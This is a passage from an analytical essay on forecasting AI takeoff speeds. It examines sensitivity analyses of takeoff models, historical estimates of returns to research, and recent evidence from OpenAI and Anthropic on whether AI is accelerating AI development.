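The percentage is sensitive to the weights on the four efficiency estimates. With the same spread around each average, equal weights would lower the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 43%, and leaving out the lowest estimate would raise it to about 70%. The share with an explosion can't be higher than these figures, because an explosion also requires the capability condition.

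### Ranges that decide the ranking

A Sobol index measures an input's importance given its range, so a modeller who is overconfident about an input will make it look unimportant. Suppose that someone narrowed efficiency growth to between 0.76 and 1.12, which is a quarter of Tadepalli's spread on a logarithmic scale. For the efficiency condition alone, the two indices would change as follows:

| Range for efficiency growth | Index of efficiency growth | Index of growth in research staff |
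|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 2.02 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.76 to 1.12 | 12% | 59% |

Forecasters should turn to measuring staff growth if good data justified the narrower range, but if the modeller merely underestimated the uncertainty, following the table would lead them to study the wrong input.

The range for staff growth may be too narrow. It describes leading AI companies, where staff numbers have more than doubled every year. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, a rate of 0.21, far below the range. Using that number would raise efficiency returns to about 4.4. It may be the right one to use, because the price data come from open models, which many companies build.

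The index of zero for time-horizon growth reflects only the uncertainty in METR's trend since 2023. The slower trend since 2019, which corresponds to a rate of 1.29, is also outside the range. Including it would probably change little, since capability returns would still be 2.3 at the other baselines.

Software sometimes limits which ranges a reader can try. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* changed two unmeasured inputs in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model of when transformative AI will arrive. The forecast was fairly sensitive to both, but the online tool stalled on values too far from the original ones.

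### Inputs that move together

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. But inputs from unrelated sources can still be correlated. If algorithms improve quickly, software's share of time-horizon growth, s, and efficiency growth would both be high. Modeling this correlation would make the two conditions hold or fail together somewhat more often. The effect is probably small, because s has little influence on the result.

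Correlations between inputs also make the indices harder to interpret. If two inputs usually rise together, learning the value of one tells you something about the other, so the variance no longer divides neatly into shares for each input and for their interactions.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds correlations between inputs into the 10,000 runs of the Full Takeoff Model. If investment in one area of AI grows quickly in a run, it usually grows quickly in the others too. The computing power needed to train AGI also rises and falls with the distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common.

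He also redrew most of the inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which he thought false in 2023. This lowered the median distance from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which made the median takeoff about a year shorter than the five years in his best-guess run, where every input had its most plausible value. The possibility that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened it by another year.

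In the model's *Monte Carlo analysis*, the mean takeoff time is 5.1 years, well above the median, because takeoff takes longer than 12.5 years in a tenth of the runs.

### Factors with no input to vary

An index measures the importance only of inputs that the model includes. Tadepalli's model leaves out a ceiling on software and the computing power used for experiments, so neither appears in the table of indices. The work on ceilings and on substitution between labour and chips suggests that either could determine whether progress accelerates. The model also treats AI with better research taste than any human only as an efficiency gain, so it omits the main cause of takeoff in the AI Futures Model.

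When a model includes such a factor, the modeller can test it. The Full Takeoff Model gradually lowers the returns to both hardware and software research until they reach zero at a physical limit. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that the hardware limit makes little difference as long as it is at least 10^25 operations per dollar. That result applies to the period before AGI, which the report forecasts. After AGI, progress could come much closer to the limits.

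The ranking of inputs also depends on which output is studied. Tadepalli's indices measure how much each input affects whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run. If the output were the amount of progress in the first year, the initial speed-up might well be the most influential input, but this model doesn't include it.

### Which parts of a large model matter?

The Full Takeoff Model has many more inputs than Tadepalli's, and the importance analysis that came with it was simpler. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. In Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the group itself describes this analysis as "superficial". It moved each input from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up, with the others fixed. From the results, Davidson ranked the most important inputs for takeoff speed:

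1. The computing power needed to train AGI
2. The distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI
3. How much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier research is to automate than the wider economy
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far longer thinking time can replace a larger training run

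This method works least well for the top two inputs, because they depend on each other. If AGI needs only slightly more computing power than today's largest training run, the distance to it can't be large. Varying one input while holding the other fixed can therefore produce impossible combinations, which the Monte Carlo simulation mostly avoids.

Davidson measured the first input's effect better by running the Monte Carlo simulation twice. Lowering the median requirement for AGI from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years and brought the median arrival of full automation forward by almost ten years. This comparison doesn't depend on a single starting point, because all the other inputs kept varying. It needs only one extra simulation, so it is practical even for models too slow for a full set of Sobol indices.

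Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, spent about three hours reviewing GATE, Epoch AI's later model of AI and the economy. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that the paper modelled many things without making clear how much each one mattered, and asked whether including the computing power used to run AI changed the results at all. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much less aggressive than his own median forecast, and he couldn't work out which inputs were responsible.

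He had skimmed parts of the paper, so he may have missed some of the answers, but few readers will spend longer on a model than he did. Epoch AI could have answered his question about computing power by running GATE with and without that component. A ranking of the inputs would have shown him where to look for the source of the gap.

It wouldn't have resolved his larger objection. As far as he could tell, GATE in effect left out the possibility that AI would work faster or better than people, and he suspected that no setting on the website could correct for this.

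## Judging what history can supply

A simulation needs a range for every input, and forecasters take the range for r from the history of other fields. How much they can learn from that history depends on how closely those fields resemble AI research during a takeoff, when the AI systems that researchers are improving also do the research.

### What a good analogue would need

The ideal historical case would be a field whose product did the field's own research, so that each improvement added to the effort behind the next. It would have separate yearly records of research input and progress. Research input would also have grown faster in some years than in others, for reasons unrelated to progress, so that its effect on progress could be measured.

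No field has yet automated its own research. Until recently, people did nearly all research and machines only helped them. If a field had automated itself, it would already have shown whether an intelligence explosion follows. Forecasters therefore have to choose between poorly recorded cases that have some kind of feedback loop and better recorded cases that have none.

Chip design has a partial feedback loop, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec built early models of an intelligence explosion in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. The real loop caused no explosion, and Moore's law is classically given as a steady doubling every two years. But design software took over only part of the work, as engineers still decided what to build and factories still had to make it. Tadepalli's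 limit on half-automated research implies that such a field could improve steadily even if full automation would make it accelerate.

World population has a more complete loop. People have ideas that improve technology, better technology supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer studied this loop in 1993 and, according to Ord, found that population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations produced hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

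The data behind this are weak because nobody counted people for almost all of that million years. The early figures are modern reconstructions, and the shape of the curve depends on them. Population also serves as both the research input and the measure of progress, so we can't use the record to work out how much progress a given amount of effort produced. The loop itself broke down in the late 20th century, when technology kept improving but population growth slowed because richer families had fewer children. An AI company would have no similar reason to run fewer copies of its AI. Each turn of Kremer's loop also took decades, because children had to grow up, whereas AI research may need only months.

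Kremer's case suggests that a loop between ideas and the number of minds producing them can accelerate for a long time, but it doesn't provide a value of r for software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites research on economic growth models to argue that a runaway loop in automated research is plausible, and this kind of evidence can't support a much stronger claim.

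Transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, which makes a distant ceiling for software easier to believe but is weak evidence about acceleration. The cost halved about every 16 months, and sustaining that rate took ever more research and new factories. Transistors also contributed only partly to their own improvement, through their use in chip design.

### Direct estimates of r

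Other fields lack AI's feedback loop but have better records. Analysts measure how much progress human effort produced in those fields, and forecasters assume that AI effort would have the same effect. Most estimates come from two sources. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared methods for estimating r and applied them to several fields. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill applied one of those methods to AI.

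| Field | Central r | Interval | Measure of research input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | tests per day | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | authors | Erdil and colleagues |
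| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | authors | Erdil and colleagues |

Tadepalli calculated the interval for chess from a published standard error of 0.15. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors instead of papers and got 1.44.

Chess has the best data. The ratings of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, show how much more efficient it has become over the years. A gain of about 99 rating points is equivalent to doubling computing power. Erdil and colleagues compared 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency with the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, its main testing platform. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48.

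This record is detailed enough to check whether research input matters. A version of the growth law in which tests have no effect fits significantly worse. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and compared them on the rest, the version with research input did slightly better. The causation could still be reversed, since developers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. The researchers found no way to correct for this.

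For the AI fields in the table, the estimates combine an average rate of progress, the only progress data available, with the growth in research input and very broad starting assumptions about λ and β. Those assumptions alone implied a 90% range for r of about 0.03 to 37. Adding a single data point narrowed the range for computer vision to between 0.82 and 2.42. The narrower range depends on the growth law being right, which can't be tested with a single average.

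The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, is based on evidence that is among the weakest. These programs check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Erdil and colleagues relied on a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years, and so assumed the same rate for the algorithms.

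### Falling research productivity in the wider economy

Estimates for the economy as a whole are much lower. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined research input and progress across the US economy and in several industries, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimated an r of about 0.32 for the whole economy, which means that doubling productivity requires cumulative research to grow about ninefold. From 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%.

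Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on assuming that the extra researchers should have made a difference. Alexey Guzey and colleagues had criticised the choice of input measure in 2021, arguing that reasonable alternatives change the results, especially for Moore's law.

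Bloom and colleagues knew how hard it is to match research to results. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but the price fell because of better electric generators as well as fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They couldn't construct a record of all the relevant research, so they left the case out.

AI has the same problem. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of language papers misses that work, while a count of all vision papers would include much that never helped language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the resulting r may be too low. But academic ideas may often fail at the scale of the largest models, and if so, it would be right to leave most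 of them out.

### Why the record gives a ratio

A record of steady growth can be used to estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, but not λ or β separately, because any pair with the same ratio fits the record equally well. Suppose r is 1.4 and computing power plays no role. Then λ = 0.35 with β = 0.25 and λ = 1.4 with β = 1 both fit. If AI takes over the research and the first doubling takes 11 days, software with no ceiling would reach infinity after five and a half months with the first pair and a month and a half with the second.

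Real growth is never perfectly steady, so a historical record usually contains some information about the separate values of λ and β. The amount depends on the correlation ρ between the logarithms of research input and the level of progress. For separating λ from β, n observations count as only about n × (1 − ρ²). In the US economic data, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations count as about three.

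In chess, the number of tests didn't follow the program's progress so closely, and Erdil and colleagues could estimate both β and λ fairly well. For computer vision, they got a β of 0.99 (90% interval 0.22 to 4.05) and a λ of 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02). Their starting assumptions had put the median of both at 1, so the data hardly changed the estimate of β. A λ above 1 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill find such values unrealistic but hope the ratio of the two is still roughly right.

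The ratio can be badly wrong if growth isn't steady. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while the number of tests grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted 0.83. If the fitted values are right, Stockfish was still benefiting from easy early improvements, and its efficiency growth was falling by more than a tenth each year and would eventually have slowed to about 19% a year.

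The same mistake could affect forecasts for AI. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns also comes from dividing one growth rate by another, and correcting for an overestimate as large as the one in chess would reduce it to less than 0.4. The estimate could also be too low. Ho and Whitfill think reasoning models may have sped up software progress, and if growth is speeding up, the division underestimates r.

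### Separating labour from computing power

A software intelligence explosion adds labour but no chips. In the historical data both usually grew, which brings in a third unknown, the weight of labour α. Under steady growth:

β × growth of software = λ × (α × growth of labour + (1 − α) × growth of computing power)

Ho and Whitfill tried to measure both inputs at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. They estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, while spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. They based the weight of computing power on its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which gives a share of 59%. A more detailed calculation gave about 75%, and they took the average, 67%.

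Spending shares reveal the true weights only under certain conditions, including competitive markets. The table shows what their growth rates imply for other weights. They used only the last row.

| Weight of computing power | λ/β | Returns when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 16% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 67% | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Every row fits the same three growth rates. The estimate of λ/β changes by only about a quarter from the first row to the last, but the returns that matter for an explosion fall by three quarters. On these figures, progress accelerates only if the weight on computing power is below about 16%. The calculation counts only gains in training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for smarter models would roughly double the returns in every row, but the last would still be below 1.

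The chess estimate has the same ambiguity. Each test requires labour to devise a change and computing power to try it. If the two contributed equally, an r of 0.83 for tests would mean an r of only about 0.41 for labour alone.

The correlation between hiring and chip purchases would matter less if companies had sometimes hired many people without buying chips, or bought many chips without hiring. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this problem by using changes in relative prices, but their results contradicted each other.

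### How a takeoff would differ from the past

Even a perfect estimate of r from historical records would describe only human researchers, so it couldn't settle whether copies of one AI would duplicate each other's work more or less than people do. They might duplicate it more because they tend to have the same ideas, or less because they can share everything they learn.

The change in research effort would also be far larger. The number of Stockfish tests rose about tenfold in 11 years, and research input in the US economy rose about 30-fold in 66 years. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a sudden 900-fold rise in labour. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the growth law for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, and that there is little reason to expect it to hold for such a jump.

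The measures of progress are narrow as well. Most cover four to eleven years and track how much less computing power AI needs to reach a fixed score on one benchmark. Eth and Davidson collected widely varying estimates, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure covers only a short period, so it may reflect a burst of early improvements.

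A takeoff depends on improving the best systems, and gains measured at a fixed score may be a poor guide to that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow. Such changes would add much less once the stock of chips stopped growing. It also suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most software progress. Developers had the whole internet to draw on, and AI researchers can't find another source like it. They might be able to produce better data, for instance by designing training tasks or filtering out bad examples, but the historical record doesn't show how quickly they could do so.

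Epoch AI also argues that some earlier analyses made an explosion look less likely than it is, because they used estimates of software progress that were too low.

### Is a rough reference class better than none?

Eth and Davidson know that each measurement of progress is uncertain, but think that several together can give a decent estimate. They give most weight to language models, because there is more data on them than on other AI fields and they are the most likely basis for AI that can do research. A guess based on no measurements would be at least as uncertain and harder to criticise.

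This is a good argument against extreme forecasts. The central estimates for software all lie between 0.8 and 3.6, so someone who is sure that r is 0.1 or 10 should explain why AI research is so unlike every field measured so far. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether r is above 1. Only the intervals for language models and SAT solvers lie entirely above 1, and neither estimate accounts for what happens if computing power stops growing.

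The variation between fields also shows how wide a forecaster's range for r should be. If r had been close to 1.4 in every field, a narrow range would be reasonable for AI. The estimates vary enough to support something nearer to Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6.

But some of the variation comes from the methods. The highest central estimate for software is 4.3 times the lowest, and for chess alone the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.9. Dividing growth rates puts r above 1 in all five software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. Their more careful methods give a lower r in every field, and for chess, which has the best data, r falls below 1.

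Estimates of r also depend on which fields analysts choose, and they tend to choose fields where they can see progress. Eth and Davidson cite a wider survey of many families of algorithms over several decades. For problems with very large datasets, nearly half the families had hardly improved. If research on them was still growing, their r would be close to zero. Those families may be poor models for AI, which has improved quickly for years, but leaving them out makes high returns look more typical of software than they are.

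### What company records would add

AI research is becoming the closest analogue, since AI does a growing share of the work. The companies that do this research have records that outsiders lack. They could measure their models' efficiency every month, instead of relying on an average over several years, and record staff time separately from the computing power used for experiments.

More varied records would help more than longer ones. If research input and progress at a company were as closely correlated as in the US economy, three years of monthly data would separate λ from β about as well as two uncorrelated observations. With a correlation of 0.5, the same data would be equivalent to 27 such observations. The most useful periods would be those in which a hiring freeze or a chip shortage changed one input but not the other.

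Companies could also create that variation deliberately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. Other experiments could test how much progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing the algorithms requires a training run nearly as large as the largest ones, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on their post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and proposed studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks.

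Some of that information already exists. Anthropic has divided its work on model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli couldn't use the results because the company published only totals. With the full list, forecasters could see which research tasks AI can do instead of inferring it from the length of METR's test tasks. Repeating the ratings every few months would show how quickly the human share is shrinking.

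Even with records of today's research, λ would still be uncertain for an all-AI workforce. Trammell proposes testing ever larger teams of AI agents, which could provide an estimate of λ before any company has automated all its research.

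## Testing a model with little data

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so nobody can compare a takeoff model with the event it forecasts. But forecasters can check a model's fitting method, its account of past years and its predictions for the next few months. The easiest check takes an afternoon and no data, while the hardest requires an AI company to experiment on its own staff.

### Recovering a known answer

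A recovery test shows whether a fitting method can find parameter values that the modeller already knows. The modeller chooses the values, uses the model's equations to generate a short record, adds noise, and fits the model to the record as if it were real.

Suppose that research labour doubles every year while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Someone measures software efficiency every six months for four years, which gives nine measurements. Each has a typical error of half a doubling, or about 41%. The value of r is 0.9 in one hypothetical world and 1.3 in another. All figures in this example are calculated from the growth law.

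If growth is steady, software doubles 0.9 times a year in one world and 1.3 times a year in the other. Fitting a straight line to the nine points gives r with a standard error of 0.13. The resulting error rate is tolerable for so little data. About 22% of the records with a true r of 0.9 give an estimate above 1, and about 1% of those with a true r of 1.3 give an estimate below 1.

The method does much worse if growth isn't steady. In the next pair of worlds, λα is 0.3 and software starts out growing faster than it can keep up:

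| | True r of 0.9 | True r of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings a year at the start | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Doublings a year after four years | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total doublings in four years | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| r estimated from the growth rates | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After full automation, with no ceiling | progress slows | progress accelerates |

Both records give the same wrong estimate but lead to opposite forecasts. The two curves never differ by more than 0.3 doublings, which is less than the typical error of a single measurement. A forecaster who knew that one of these two curves was right would still identify it only about 63% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical error would have to fall from 41% to about 7%. Dividing growth rates overestimated r for computer chess in the same way.

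A recovery test can show that a method fails, but it can't show that the growth law is true, because the modeller used that law to invent the data. A modeller can also check whether the method would detect a wrong growth law, by inventing data with one model and fitting them with another. For example, the data could come from a model in which a shortage of chips caps research. If the usual method still gives an r confidently above 1, it would also miss such a cap in real data.

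### Backtests and reruns

A backtest starts a model at a past date, gives it only the data available then, and compares its forecast with what happened. titotal ran a partial backtest of AI 2027 by checking it against earlier years, which exposed an implausible speed-up from AI. Backtests are a weak test of takeoff models because people did nearly all the research in the years they cover. Two models can give the same results for those years and still give completely different forecasts for what happens once AI takes over the research.

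When Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, its forecast for human-level AI was about 2040, and the median of its random runs was 2043. Rerunning the same equations with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the difference of roughly a decade comes entirely from the inputs.

The equations may still be wrong. The model calculates AI spending for each year, for instance, so if real spending rose faster than in the 2023 run, the spending rule was wrong, even if a modeller can correct the forecast by entering a new starting value. To separate the two kinds of error, the modeller should give the original equations the true inputs for 2023 and compare the results for 2026 with actual spending, chip prices and software efficiency. Any remaining error comes from the equations or from inputs that nobody has measured.

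Lowering one unmeasured input, the guess at the computing power needed to train AGI, moved the model's median date by almost ten years. If a forecaster lowers that guess because recent AI systems seem impressive, the new date mostly reflects that impression. The forecast would be more informative if the forecaster updated the measured inputs first, recorded the resulting date, and only then revised the guesses.

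A rerun also can't show that the new date is right, because the forecasted event still hasn't happened. The change from 2040 to about 2030 shows only how unstable the forecast was.

### Predictions written down in advance

A forecaster can explain almost any result after seeing it. Writing a prediction down beforehand prevents this if the prediction states what will be measured, who will measure it, when, and which result would count against each model. The models' predictions must also differ by more than the measurement error. Values of r just above and just below 1 imply nearly the same early progress, so short-term predictions can't distinguish between them.

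In August 2025, tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that AI 2027's superexponential line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. tdko considered this strong evidence against the line, since no model seemed likely to improve on GPT-5 that much in under five months.

The superexponential line was too early, but METR's later measurements don't support a plain exponential either. If the 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025 and doubled every 131 days, it would reach four hours in October 2026. METR's later, larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, and a similar correction to the 80% horizon would move the date to July. METR measured about four hours in May 2026, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was months after the superexponential date and months before the exponential one, so a forecaster who had written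 down both predictions would have had to count the result against both.

The result of the test also depends on which measure is used. Naam estimated a 16-minute horizon for real work at OpenAI in late 2026, far below either curve. Forecasters who predict a "time horizon" should therefore specify whose tasks they mean.

A threshold set in advance can't settle a dispute between forecasters if its wording is too vague to determine whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had defined an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR couldn't say for certain, even though it had seen extensive private data.

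### Measuring the input that matters most

The test that takes the most resources is measuring an input that the forecast depends on. Tadepalli ranks efficiency growth as the most important input. For progress in the first year after automation, the initial speed-up is at least as important, and controlled studies of today's AI are the closest available evidence of its size.

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled study of experienced open-source developers, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Their self-reports were wrong even about the direction of the effect, at least for the models of that time.

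There is reason to distrust surveys of AI companies' staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The problems included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from developers.

Controlled studies have problems too. METR was running a longer version of its trial, but developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part, or may withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand. Either would make AI look less useful than it is. The trial also measured programming, while a takeoff depends on research. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to develop better measures of AI research automation.

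METR has since tried a measure closer to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. Costs include staff time, running the AI, and computing power for experiments.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. In 82 steps since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains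 of two older models turned out to be noise. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This result covers one small task that people had already optimised heavily, and METR considers the estimate of human effort very uncertain. But the contest is unusually useful for estimating r because the hardware stays the same. The 33-fold gain equals about 350 improvements of 1%, which at 16 hours each would have taken about 5,600 hours. If contributors recorded their hours for every step, a modeller could see whether later improvements took more work and estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

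Research taste is harder to measure because the choice of test cases can determine the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and showed AI models only the work up to that point. An AI judge that knew how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence about how fast taste improves, which is an input to the AI Futures Model. Neither the 64% nor the 20% measures how AI's taste compares with a researcher's overall.

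### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

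These figures are evidence about the growth of effective compute in pretraining, which combines chips and software. We can't calculate r from them, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much research effort went into each improvement. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

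gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simple explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and one of its executives described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply ordinary human research that had piled up, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining.

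The data fit this account fairly well. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The sevenfold acceleration therefore compares 2026 with a period in which loss mostly stayed flat. By November 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. From GPT-4 to that model, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice the rate before 2026. If the research did accumulate, that average describes its pace better than the steep line does.

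Part of the standstill may also come from the measurement. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Zvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real progress and made the later acceleration look sharper. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but can't rule it out because the test set is small.

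A recovery test would help here too, because fitting two lines to 13 points always produces a bend and two slopes, even if the true record contains a single sudden drop. A modeller could invent some records with a drop, some with a bend and some with a smooth curve, sample each one at the same 13 dates, and see how often they can tell the three shapes apart from the fit.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If AI is now driving pretraining research, loss should keep falling by roughly 0.16 a year or more until it nears the lowest level the data allow. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the pace should drop back towards 0.04 once the backlog is gone. A forecaster would have to record how much computing power each new model used, since a larger training run could keep the loss falling quickly without any help from AI.

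Loss misses much of AI progress. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. A forecasting model calibrated to loss alone would have shown almost no software progress in a period when capabilities rose quickly.

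### Anthropic's faster progress

The capabilities index provides the main evidence for acceleration at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The figure bears on how quickly AI software improves, but using it to estimate the speed-up from AI requires a judgment about how much of the change AI caused.

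METR's guess was about 80%, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI can grade.

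Whether an earlier prediction was too low depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution was about 1.7 at the central estimate of 1.9 and 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval, so Greenblatt's range was too low. If AI caused a third or less, its contribution at the central estimate was 1.3 or less, which does not exceed his range.

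nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a reason to think AI's share might be small. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, so the later change may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic.

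METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can change how it trains without its total computing power growing faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also fits the explanation. Three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. Anthropic's timing counts against the explanation, because the company was already training reasoning into Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In Kaplan's figures, that model scores ten points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost the same loss, so Anthropic had benefited from better training after pretraining well before its scores sped up. METR also had interviews and internal records that nostalgebraist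 didn't.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers a third reading, based on redrawing METR's chart in several ways. A sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the data quite well. Some of the unreleased models on the chart also appear to be versions of public ones, which would mean the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

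The rows below show the different scores these explanations imply for the coming year. The chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. The last row assumes that AI's help grows until progress is three times as fast as it was before October 2025.

| Explanation | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|
| A one-off jump and a somewhat steeper slope | about 25 points |
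| A lasting change in training methods | about 29 points |
| AI's help keeps growing | about 37 points |

A gain of 37 points would count against the first two explanations, unless the company had made another large change to its methods or bought far more chips. A gain of 27 points would not distinguish between them, because single models often differ by more than four points. It would be evidence that AI's help isn't growing rapidly, but not that AI contributes nothing.

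### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

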